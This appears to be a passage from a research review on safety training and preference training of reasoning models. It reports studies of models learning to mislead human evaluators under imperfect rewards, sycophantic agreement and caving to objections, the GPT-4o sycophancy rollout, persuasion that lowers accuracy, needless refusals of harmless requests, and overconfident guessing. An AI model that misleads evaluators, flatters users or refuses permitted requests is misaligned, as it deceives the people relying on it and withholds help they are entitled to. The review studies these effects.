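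The tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for the trace and answer together, which makes the size of the losses harder to interpret. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size scored 57.4%. Many of the reasoning model's answers may have been cut off at the limit. If safety training lengthened some traces, any answers cut off as a result would look like lost reasoning.

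The result did extend to s1.1-32B. DirectRefusal lowered its average from 68.4% to 47.0%, and the rewritten version lowered it to 60.1%. This partly replicates *Safety Tax*, though the MATH-500 score fell only to 74.4%, compared with 48.8% in that paper.

In another test, the researchers used QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. After training on rewritten data, s1.1-7B averaged 59.2% on reasoning and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time, with no measurable tax. The comparison run, which used the original data, scored exactly the same as the untrained model on all three tests in the safety average. It seems to have learned nothing about safety, so comparing the two runs can't show what rewriting contributed.

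Very few training examples can restore refusals. Ten examples raised the average share of safe answers from 38% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. Training on 100 DirectRefusal examples already lowered the MATH-500 score from 81.4% to 56.6%, so much of the usual training set may add damage with little extra safety. But models trained on so few examples can also refuse many harmless requests.

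### Six ways to write the safety data

Zhang and colleagues found much smaller losses in a study that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026. They trained three R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each training set contained 1,000 safe answers to harmful questions wrapped in jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, plus 100 answers to harmless questions. Only the safe answers differed between sets.

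The reasoning column below shows the average score on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench across the four models. The last column shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over 50 harmful questions asked plainly and with two kinds of jailbreak.

| Traces in the safety data | Mean length, tokens | Reasoning, % | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 64.8 | 58.8 |
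| R1's ordinary reasoning | 566 | 64.0 | 40.8 |
| R1, told to look for risks | 435 | 65.1 | 11.5 |
| R1, also told to refuse firmly | 397 | 62.7 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o's brief reasoning | 155 | 63.7 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o's checklist of harms | 176 | 64.1 | 4.2 |
| Empty trace and fixed refusal | 17 | 56.0 | 31.5 |

The five kinds of training data that included some reasoning changed the average score by at most about 2 points. The largest loss for a single model was 5.3 points, in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's firm refusals. Brief traces did about as well as long ones, so short safety reasoning need not shorten or weaken maths reasoning. GPT-4o's text also did little harm, although it should have been unfamiliar to all four models.

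Empty traces, by contrast, damaged different skills in different models. Qwen3-14B kept its maths scores but fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench. The 32-billion-parameter R1-distilled model kept its coding score but fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500. The 7-billion-parameter model's average didn't change. Gradual damage to shared knowledge would probably be more even across skills. A model that had learned to skip its trace on some types of prompt could produce this pattern, and its ability would then be suppressed rather than lost.

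Zhang and colleagues also explain why R1's ordinary reasoning gave poor protection. In many of its traces, R1 refused the harmful request but considered going along with the role or story around it. Filtering the data with a safety classifier doubled the proportion of such traces, from 33% to 66%, because the classifier did not flag them as harmful. In a smaller test with 250 examples, removing them as well as the other risky traces cut the rate of successful attacks from 45% to 21%. Safety training can therefore be weak because of the content of its examples, and training harder on the same examples might harm reasoning without fixing the problem.

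The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain much of the disagreement with *Safety Tax*. Zhang and colleagues recommend 5 × 10⁻⁶ after finding that higher rates made the 7-billion-parameter model markedly worse at reasoning and also less safe. *Safety Tax* and the refinement study's main experiments used a rate ten times as high. Under the quadratic approximation, if a model starts at a minimum of the reasoning loss, an update ten times as long in the same direction raises that loss 100 times as much.

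Two groups trained on STAR-1 for five epochs at different learning rates, which allows a rough comparison. At the higher rate, s1.1-7B lost 17 points in the refinement study. At the lower rate, *Beyond SFT* found no average loss in an R1-distilled model of the same size and a gain of 0.5 points in Qwen3-8B. The models, batch sizes and test limits also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the learning rate alone. Still, a developer who sees a large safety tax should probably try a lower learning rate before concluding that safety and reasoning conflict.

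### Safety training with reinforcement learning

In a survey of work up to June 2025, Wang, Yu and colleagues found that most safety training for reasoning models was purely supervised. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu) comes closer to a late preference stage. It used a publicly available reward model, trained on general preferences, to score responses to the STAR-1 prompts, and the reward covered the reasoning trace as well as the answer. The training was on-policy, with a KL penalty and no maths problems.

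The R1-distilled model's average over four reasoning tests rose from 54.5% to 55.9%, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 67.7% to 68.5%. Refusals on AIR-Bench, a set of harmful requests based on regulations and company policies, rose from 26% to 66% for the R1-distilled model and from 40% to 58% for Qwen3-8B. The reasoning gains may partly be noise, and one score, Qwen3-8B's on GPQA, fell by 1.2 points. But neither model showed the large losses reported in *Safety Tax*.

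Reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training is smaller than the paper suggests. Supervised training on STAR-1's written answers, which used the same prompts, left average reasoning unchanged in the R1-distilled model and slightly higher in Qwen3-8B. The severe losses came from supervised training on a different dataset, R2D-R1, which lowered the averages by 3.9 and 7.8 points. Changing the supervised dataset therefore affected reasoning more than switching from supervised training to reinforcement learning.

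Jia and colleagues suggest that supervised training harms reasoning by making the model explore less. They measured its entropy, or uncertainty, at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" while it read AIME traces. Average entropy was 3.12 bits before safety training, 3.00 after reinforcement learning and 2.73 after supervised training. The supervised model nevertheless scored slightly higher on AIME than the original, at 46.9% compared with 46.3%.

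They also tested contrastive pivot optimisation, a form of preference training on stored text. The model labels each step of its reasoning as safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking, and is trained to prefer the correct label. This lowered average reasoning scores by 2.5 points in the R1-distilled model and 2.8 in Qwen3-8B. The drops were smaller than those from ordinary supervised training on the same R2D-R1 data, but larger than those from on-policy training with the reward model. This fits the earlier evidence that training on stored answers causes more forgetting, though the method differs from standard DPO, which compares whole answers.

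Other researchers use reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail safety reward. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a typical version, in which a response earns 1 if it meets the safety and helpfulness criteria for its prompt and 0 otherwise.

Training with a reward for safety alone can still weaken reasoning. In the paper that introduces SAVeR², a method for limiting such losses, Sun and colleagues first trained R1-distilled models with only a reward for safe responses. With GRPO, average scores across maths, coding and knowledge fell by 1.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 3.8 at 7 billion and 0.9 at 14 billion. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, gave similar losses. The 7-billion-parameter GRPO model scored lower on all five tests, so on-policy training does not reliably prevent these losses. The reward in *Beyond SFT* also favoured useful answers, which may have helped, but the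 two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Comparing the experiments

The table below gives the change in each study's average reasoning score, or in its score on a single test where one is named, in percentage points. "Supervised" means fine-tuning on written safety examples. Unsafe answers include failures to refuse requests on AIR-Bench and successful attacks in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The benchmarks differ between studies, so the safety figures are comparable only within a study.

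| Study | Starting model | Safety treatment | Reasoning change | Unsafe answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Tax* | s1.1-32B | Supervised, DirectRefusal | −30.9 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| *Safety Tax* | s1.1-32B | Supervised, SafeChain | −7.1 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| *Safety Tax* | R1-distilled 32B | Supervised, DirectRefusal | −15.2 (GPQA) | 50.7 → 6.3 |
| *Safety Tax* | R1-distilled 32B | Supervised, SafeChain | −1.0 (GPQA) | 50.7 → 42.1 |
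| *Safety Tax* | LIMO-32B | Supervised, DirectRefusal | −14.6 (GPQA) | 29.5 → 1.2 |
| *Safety Tax* | LIMO-32B | Supervised, SafeChain | −8.1 (GPQA) | 29.5 → 30.5 |
| *SafeChain* | R1-distilled 7B | Supervised, SafeChain | +0.2 (MATH-500) | 63.6 → 46.6 |
| *SafeChain* | R1-distilled 8B | Supervised, SafeChain | −3.4 (MATH-500) | 53.4 → 37.7 |
| Refinement study | s1.1-7B | Supervised, original DirectRefusal | −39.3 | 55.1 → 1.2 |
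| Refinement study | s1.1-7B | Supervised, rewritten DirectRefusal | −9.1 | 55.1 → 1.9 |
| Refinement study | s1.1-7B | Supervised, original STAR-1 | −17.1 | 55.1 → 17.1 |
| Refinement study | s1.1-7B | Supervised, rewritten STAR-1 | −13.7 | 55.1 → 4.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 32B | Supervised, brief reasoning | −1.1 | 58.8 → 6.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Four models, 7B to 32B | Supervised, empty traces | −8.8 | 58.8 → 31.5 |
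| *Beyond SFT* | R1-distilled 7B | Supervised, STAR-1 | 0.0 | 74 → 41 |
| *Beyond SFT* | R1-distilled 7B | Stored preferences | −2.5 | 74 → 59 |
| *Beyond SFT* | R1-distilled 7B | On-policy preference reward | +1.4 | 74 → 34 |
| *Beyond SFT* | Qwen3-8B | Supervised, STAR-1 | +0.5 | 60 → 49 |
| *Beyond SFT* | Qwen3-8B | Stored preferences | −2.8 | 60 → 45 |
| *Beyond SFT* | Qwen3-8B | On-policy preference reward | +0.8 | 60 → 42 |
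| Sun and colleagues | R1-distilled 7B | GRPO, safety reward only | −3.8 | 47.9 → 8.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | SAVeR², with maths and code | −1.3 (MMLU) | 5.4 → 1.2 |

Large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards directly shaped the reasoning of only one starting model, DeepSeek-R1. The others, including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, learned mainly from a stronger model's outputs; the Qwen team distilled those two from larger models. Sun and colleagues' safety result for R1 is encouraging, but the 1.3-point drop on MMLU is weak evidence about competition maths or coding because MMLU mostly tests general knowledge. Their training also included verifiable tasks, which could have protected maths and coding performance.

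It is hard to predict whether models trained on verifiable rewards would lose more or less reasoning ability than models trained by imitation. The safety stage in *Safety Tax* used as many examples as s1.1-32B had learned to reason from. A short safety stage after thousands of steps of reinforcement learning would be much smaller in proportion, which might make the reasoning harder to overwrite. But reinforcement learning tends to change a model less than supervised training does, so its effects may be easier to undo.

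A direct test of how much the training method matters would start from a checkpoint at the end of verifiable training and train separate copies on supervised refusals, with DPO on safety preferences, and on-policy with a preference reward. All three methods would use the same prompts, with repeated runs and a suitable learning rate for each method. Rufus-Air's last stage is closer to the on-policy part of this design than the experiments in the table are, but it has no matching supervised and DPO runs, so it can't show how much the choice of method mattered.

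## Whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing

Late preference training can do harm even when accuracy stays the same, if it leads people to accept more of the model's mistakes. A 2024 experiment found a large effect of this kind, but faulty training inputs probably explain part of it, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement on a reasoning model. There is more evidence about a related problem, in which models agree with users who are wrong. Both preference training and other training stages can make this worse.

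### What a higher approval rate can mean

People may approve of more answers after preference training because the correct answers have become clearer. For example, a solution to the divisibility problem is easier to accept if it explains why it subtracts 6 than if it only states 46. Approval may also rise because the wrong answers have become more convincing.

A rise in the approval rate doesn't show whether evaluators are accepting more right answers or more wrong ones. Suppose a model is right half the time, and evaluators accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 60%. If clearer writing raises their acceptance of right answers to 90%, the approval rate rises to 65%. It also rises to 65% if more convincing errors raise their acceptance of wrong answers to 50%. Wrong answers make up 31% of the accepted answers in the first case and 38% in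 the second.

Sycophancy is a separate problem, because a user who already believes the wrong answer needs no convincing. In deliberate persuasion, someone trains or instructs a model to change people's minds, and the model succeeds if it does so, whether or not its claims are true.

The false approval rate can also rise without any wrong answer becoming more convincing. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious mistakes, which evaluators accept 20% of the time, and 50 subtle ones, which they accept 60% of the time. The false approval rate is 40%. If training fixes all the obvious mistakes, the rate rises to 60%, although evaluators now accept 30 wrong answers instead of 40. Training on verifiable rewards could easily have this effect, so a fair comparison uses questions that both checkpoints get wrong.

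### The 2024 experiment

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks to test whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python solution to an algorithmic problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, and problems had 34 tests on average.

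The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then trained them with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and the other on general preferences from ChatbotArena, a site where users compare replies from two models. They had too few human ratings to fit a reward model for programming. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, which is in effect a weak verifiable reward.

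The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, which they could consult, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which model had written the answer.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Evaluators' error rate, % | False approval rate, % |
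|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

Evaluators put at least as much effort into the later model's answers. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors on the later model, depending on the setting. The programming result is statistically weaker (p = 0.049), as expected with ten evaluators.

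Before preference training, arguments for a wrong answer often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more believable. Incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic after the training, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the earlier model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

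As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for actual correctness and tested on 160 of the original 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false approval rate rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the mismatch between reward and correctness, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors more convincing.

The control also shows a drawback of rewarding only the final answer. In the reading task, the explanations were not rewarded, and evaluators often found them unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as not approving. Across the two tasks, approval rose only slightly or fell, although more of the answers were right. A model that has just been trained on verifiable rewards may have the same weakness, and a preference stage could help by making its correct answers easier to accept.

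### Faulty inputs in the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 before they were passed to the model. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story.

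Neither model could usually identify the right answer, so training could mainly improve how plausible the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the text they needed, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer inputs, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy.

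The repair undermines the finding that preference training leaves accuracy unchanged, but it provides less evidence about whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. The repaired model still gets 28% of the questions wrong, and people might accept those errors more often or less often than before the training. A reward model that can check the story should give the model less incentive to make wrong answers convincing, but how much less is an open question.

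The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read solutions. In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The reward was a pair of easy tests, though, so the result is about incomplete checking. Weak tests in the verifiable stage could produce the same side effect.

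That version also includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many developers have to shorten inputs and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates a hurried rater who can't check a long article. The argument about raters is reasonable, but the shortened stories are harder to defend because a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it has no way to answer. The reading experiment is still informative about cases where neither the model nor the reward model has enough information to determine what is true, which occur in ordinary use with questions about obscure facts, for example.

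*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some independent support. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating from evaluators, an increase of 48%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. The comparison measures the language of the responses, so it doesn't show how often people believed something false as a result.

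### How far accuracy limits the harm

If a model has accuracy a, and evaluators accept a share t of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones, then the wrong share of the accepted answers is

(1 − a)f / ( at + (1 − a)f )

Suppose evaluators accept 80% of right answers, and a preference stage raises the share of wrong answers they accept from 40% to 64%, about the same rise as in the reading experiment.

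| Accuracy | Wrong share of accepted answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 44% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 8.2% |

Over 1,000 questions, the number of accepted mistakes rises from 200 to 320 for the less accurate model and from 40 to 64 for the more accurate one. Both increases are 60%, but the more accurate model starts with far fewer mistakes. The less accurate model would need 61.5% accuracy to bring the share of accepted answers that are wrong back down to 33%.

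Strong reasoning therefore limits the harm only where it makes answers more accurate, as in maths and programming, and not on questions where it doesn't help, such as a date the model never learned. If a user asks equal numbers of both kinds of question, and the model gets 90% of the first kind right and 50% of the second, five sixths of the accepted mistakes are on the second kind. The real proportion could be higher if people who have seen the model do well at maths check its other answers less carefully.

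### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a chat model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that increased sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

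Adding user ratings to the reward can lead training to favor answers that agree with a mistaken user. Suppose the main reward scores a polite correction 0.3 points above an agreeing answer, while the user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.5 points higher. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the correction scores 0.14 points higher overall. If they make up half, the agreeing answer scores 0.10 points higher, and it leads whenever their share exceeds 37.5%. A late training stage that mixes several rewards has the same weakness, because a sound reward keeps the correction ahead only while it outweighs the others.

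OpenAI's usual tests didn't catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no launch test tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It has since promised to add such tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the model's system prompt.

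The incident shows that a reward based on approval can cause harm in a widely used product, but GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI published no comparison that isolates the new reward's effect. User ratings may also be riskier than ratings from paid annotators. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are judging replies to their own prompts, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who do this reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the prompt.

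### When a preference reward amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found that the public reward models it tested favoured agreement with a mistaken user on about 30 to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Preference rewards therefore often teach a model to correct the user, but on a large minority of prompts they teach it to agree with the user's mistake.

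The increase in agreement also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If training triples the odds of agreeing, a model that accepted the user's wrong answer 30% of the time will accept it 56% of the time, while a model that accepted it 1% of the time will reach only 3%. A model that is sure of its own answer rarely agrees with the user, so training has little agreement to reward. Enough optimisation can still overcome this, since multiplying the odds by 20 would take the second model from 1% to 17%.

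Being sure of an answer does not always mean holding on to it. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured how firmly 13 checkpoints from five model families held their answers to multiple-choice questions. Their measure is the model's lead:

lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

A suggestion switches a model to the suggested answer only if it removes the original answer's whole lead, measured here as the natural log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. If a model gives 46 a probability of 80% and 52 a probability of 20%, 46 leads by 1.4. At 98% and 2%, it leads by 3.9. Suggesting 52 would change the answer in the first case but not in the second if the suggestion reduced the lead by 2.

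Base models already deferred to claims in the prompt, more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Post-training made models hold their answers more firmly, which should help them resist such claims. But when the user objected after the model had answered, every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers more often than its base model. If the objection named an alternative, most gave up firmly held answers nearly as readily as loosely held ones. Good reasoning may therefore protect a model better from a hint in the question than from a later objection. However, the models in these tests answered with a single letter, and a reasoning model that reworks the problem after an objection might resist better.

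### Which training stage adds the agreement

Researchers have long blamed preference training for sycophancy, but until recently few had compared the stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families for three behaviours: abandoning a correct maths or medical answer under pressure, siding with the user's opinion, and supporting the user uncritically in personal matters. Two of the families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained on preferences and then on verifiable rewards. Their results are below, with rates in per cent and changes in percentage points.

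| Model and behaviour | Rate after supervised fine-tuning | Change in preference stage | Change in verifiable stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, abandons correct answer | 60.5 | +3.3 | +4.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, sides with opinion | 79.6 | +2.2 | +11.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, uncritical support | 83.9 | +4.0 | −1.1 |
| Tülu 3 8B, abandons correct answer | 50.9 | −5.8 | +0.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, sides with opinion | 84.8 | +7.2 | +1.5 |
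| Tülu 3 8B, uncritical support | 74.5 | −0.8 | +0.3 |

On average, the preference stage added 1.7 points and the verifiable-reward stage added 2.9, although most of the 2.9 came from one large rise in OLMo 3. In the third family, SmolLM3, preference training lowered two scores and left the other unchanged. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. It may still come indirectly from preference training, because stronger models that had been through such training wrote much of the fine-tuning data.

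*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect in the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. The researchers objected in 11 different ways to the model's correct answers to 1,000 general knowledge questions. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards, and the later training on verifiable rewards left the rate about the same. The odds of giving way rose by a factor of about 3.5 in this study and only 1.15 on the other study's maths and medical questions, so the other study's higher starting rate doesn't explain the difference. The size of the effect evidently depends a great deal on the questions and the wording of the objections.

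Blank and colleagues traced much of the rise to the models that wrote the preference data. OLMo 3's preference stage used DPO, and in half of its pairs a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6%. Hardly any examples showed a user disputing a fact, and none showed the model giving in wrongly, so a developer reading the data would not have noticed the problem.

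Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from a mixed pool of models, slightly reduced the tendency. Replacing it with pairs from the same two Qwen models more than doubled the rate. These results concern DPO and similar methods that train on stored pairs. On-policy training with a reward model doesn't pick up a difference between two source models in this way, but the reward model may have learned to favor agreement from its own data.

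*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) comes closest to addressing reasoning models. Huang and Cai tested 741 checkpoints from 30 training runs. They wrote moral judgements into the conversation as the model's own, then pressured the model to change them. Between the base model and the released model, the tendency to give way typically changed by about 11 percentage points, up in some runs and down in others. For OLMo 3 7B, the chat version gave way less than the base model and the reasoning version gave way more, each by roughly 15 points or less.

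Preference training may have played only a small part in the reasoning version. Its supervised checkpoint already predicted 89% of the pattern of questions on which the finished model gave way under pressure, beyond what its behaviour without pressure could predict. The checkpoint after preference training predicted 91%. For the chat version, the figures were 53% and 92%. However, the main measure is based directly on the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, so the reasoning model could not write a trace first.

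### Training a model to persuade

Developers can also deliberately train models to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Post-training raised the models' persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims and found that where these methods made a model more persuasive, they systematically made it less accurate.

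The experiment shows that training can move persuasiveness and accuracy in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that a normal late preference stage makes a model less truthful. A persuasion reward favors answers that change someone's opinion, whereas a preference reward favors answers that a rater likes better than others, and raters can like an answer because it is accurate or admits doubt. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the models persuaded people largely by giving a lot of information quickly. A reader has little time to check each claim in such an answer, as the evaluators with three minutes per story also found.

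### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have measured false approval or sycophancy just before and just after a late preference stage in a reasoning model trained on verifiable rewards. Wen and colleagues started from models trained only to imitate example answers. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, preference training comes before the verifiable-reward stage. The training reports for R1, Qwen3-32B and Rufus-Air compare checkpoints from before and after a late preference stage, but they measure accuracy and preference scores, not how often people accept wrong answers.

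A developer with both checkpoints could run the test fairly cheaply. Evaluators would judge each checkpoint's answers to questions that both get wrong, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. They would also judge enough correct answers to show whether those had become clearer. About 65 wrong answers per checkpoint would usually be enough to detect a rise in the false approval rate from 40% to 64%, but detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400. A model with 90% accuracy would have to attempt about 4,000 questions to make that many mistakes, so harder questions would be more practical. The test should also include questions where long reasoning doesn't help, since accuracy offers less protection there.

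## Hedging, refusal and confidence after the last stage

A wrong answer usually does less harm if it is presented as uncertain, because the reader then has a reason to check it. The false approval rate therefore depends partly on how much confidence a model expresses, which a late training stage can raise or lower. Many reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt, while safety data can teach a model to add warnings and to refuse. Training on verifiable rewards may already have taught the model to guess, so some of the caution added later could be useful.

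### Four behaviours that can look like caution

| Behaviour | Situation | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stating real uncertainty | The model has a fair idea when a bridge opened | "Probably 1932, but I'm only about 60% sure." |
| Declining for lack of knowledge | The model has no idea when it opened | "I don't know when it opened." |
| Adding a needless caveat | The model always solves the divisibility problem | "46, but I could be wrong, so please ask a mathematician." |
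| Refusing a harmless request | A nursing student asks how much paracetamol is dangerous | "I can't discuss overdoses." |

Abstention is when a model declines to give a definite answer because it lacks the knowledge or the question can't be answered. Whether a caveat is needless depends on how often the model is right. If a model says it is only about 60% sure of a date, that is informative if it gets 60% of such dates right, but misleading if it gets 99% right.

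Late preference and safety training can have opposite effects on how cautious a model's answers are. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, preference training discourages honest doubt as well as needless caveats. Safety examples that end in refusals or warnings encourage the model to refuse or warn, even when a request is harmless.

### Scoring confidence on five answers

Suppose a model answers five questions and states how confident it is in each answer.

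| Answer | Stated confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| 3 | 90% | Wrong | 0.81 |
| 4 | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
| 5 | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence q and the result c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) · Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

For these five answers it is 1.35 / 5, or 0.27. Zero is perfect.

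Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups answers with similar confidence into bins and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The model got two of its three 90% answers right, a gap of 23.3 points, and one of its two 60% answers, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.18. Real tests need far more than five answers, because one lucky guess can greatly change the accuracy of a small bin.

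A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a reader tell which answers to check. If the model gave all five answers 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, because three of them were right, and its Brier score would be 0.24. If it gave them all 100%, both measures would be 0.4, the share of wrong answers.

When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Training that makes the model more accurate can therefore lower the ECE even if its average confidence stays the same.

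### How right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

A verifiable reward usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a mistake. A guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while abstaining always gets 0.

GRPO strongly reinforces a rare correct guess when correct answers earn a reward of 1 and both abstentions and wrong answers earn 0. If a model tries a question eight times, abstains seven times and guesses correctly once, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The correct guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38. If the guess were wrong, all eight rewards and advantages would be zero. Training therefore doesn't discourage a wrong guess when every other attempt is an abstention.

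A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9 points.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how a plain right-or-wrong reward affects a model's confidence. They trained a pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. They trained a second copy using reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which also scores the model's stated confidence.

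| Test | Training | Accuracy, % | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests | None | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Six other tests | Right-or-wrong reward | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Six other tests | RLCR | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

According to the abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the ECE improved. This was because the model became more accurate, not because it became less confident. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, its accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 100%, and its Brier score equals its ECE. This pattern appears when a model reports near-total confidence in practically every answer. On the six other tests, accuracy barely changed, so it did not offset the extra confidence, and the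 ECE rose.

The original model was hardly better. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on HotpotQA was about 93%. It was only slightly more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. The model was already badly overconfident, and training with the right-or-wrong reward removed what little information its confidence contained.

### Rewarding honest confidence

RLCR subtracts the squared error from the usual reward:

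reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating a confidence of q = p. For an answer with an even chance of being right, the average reward is 0 if the model claims certainty and 0.25 if it states 50% confidence. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

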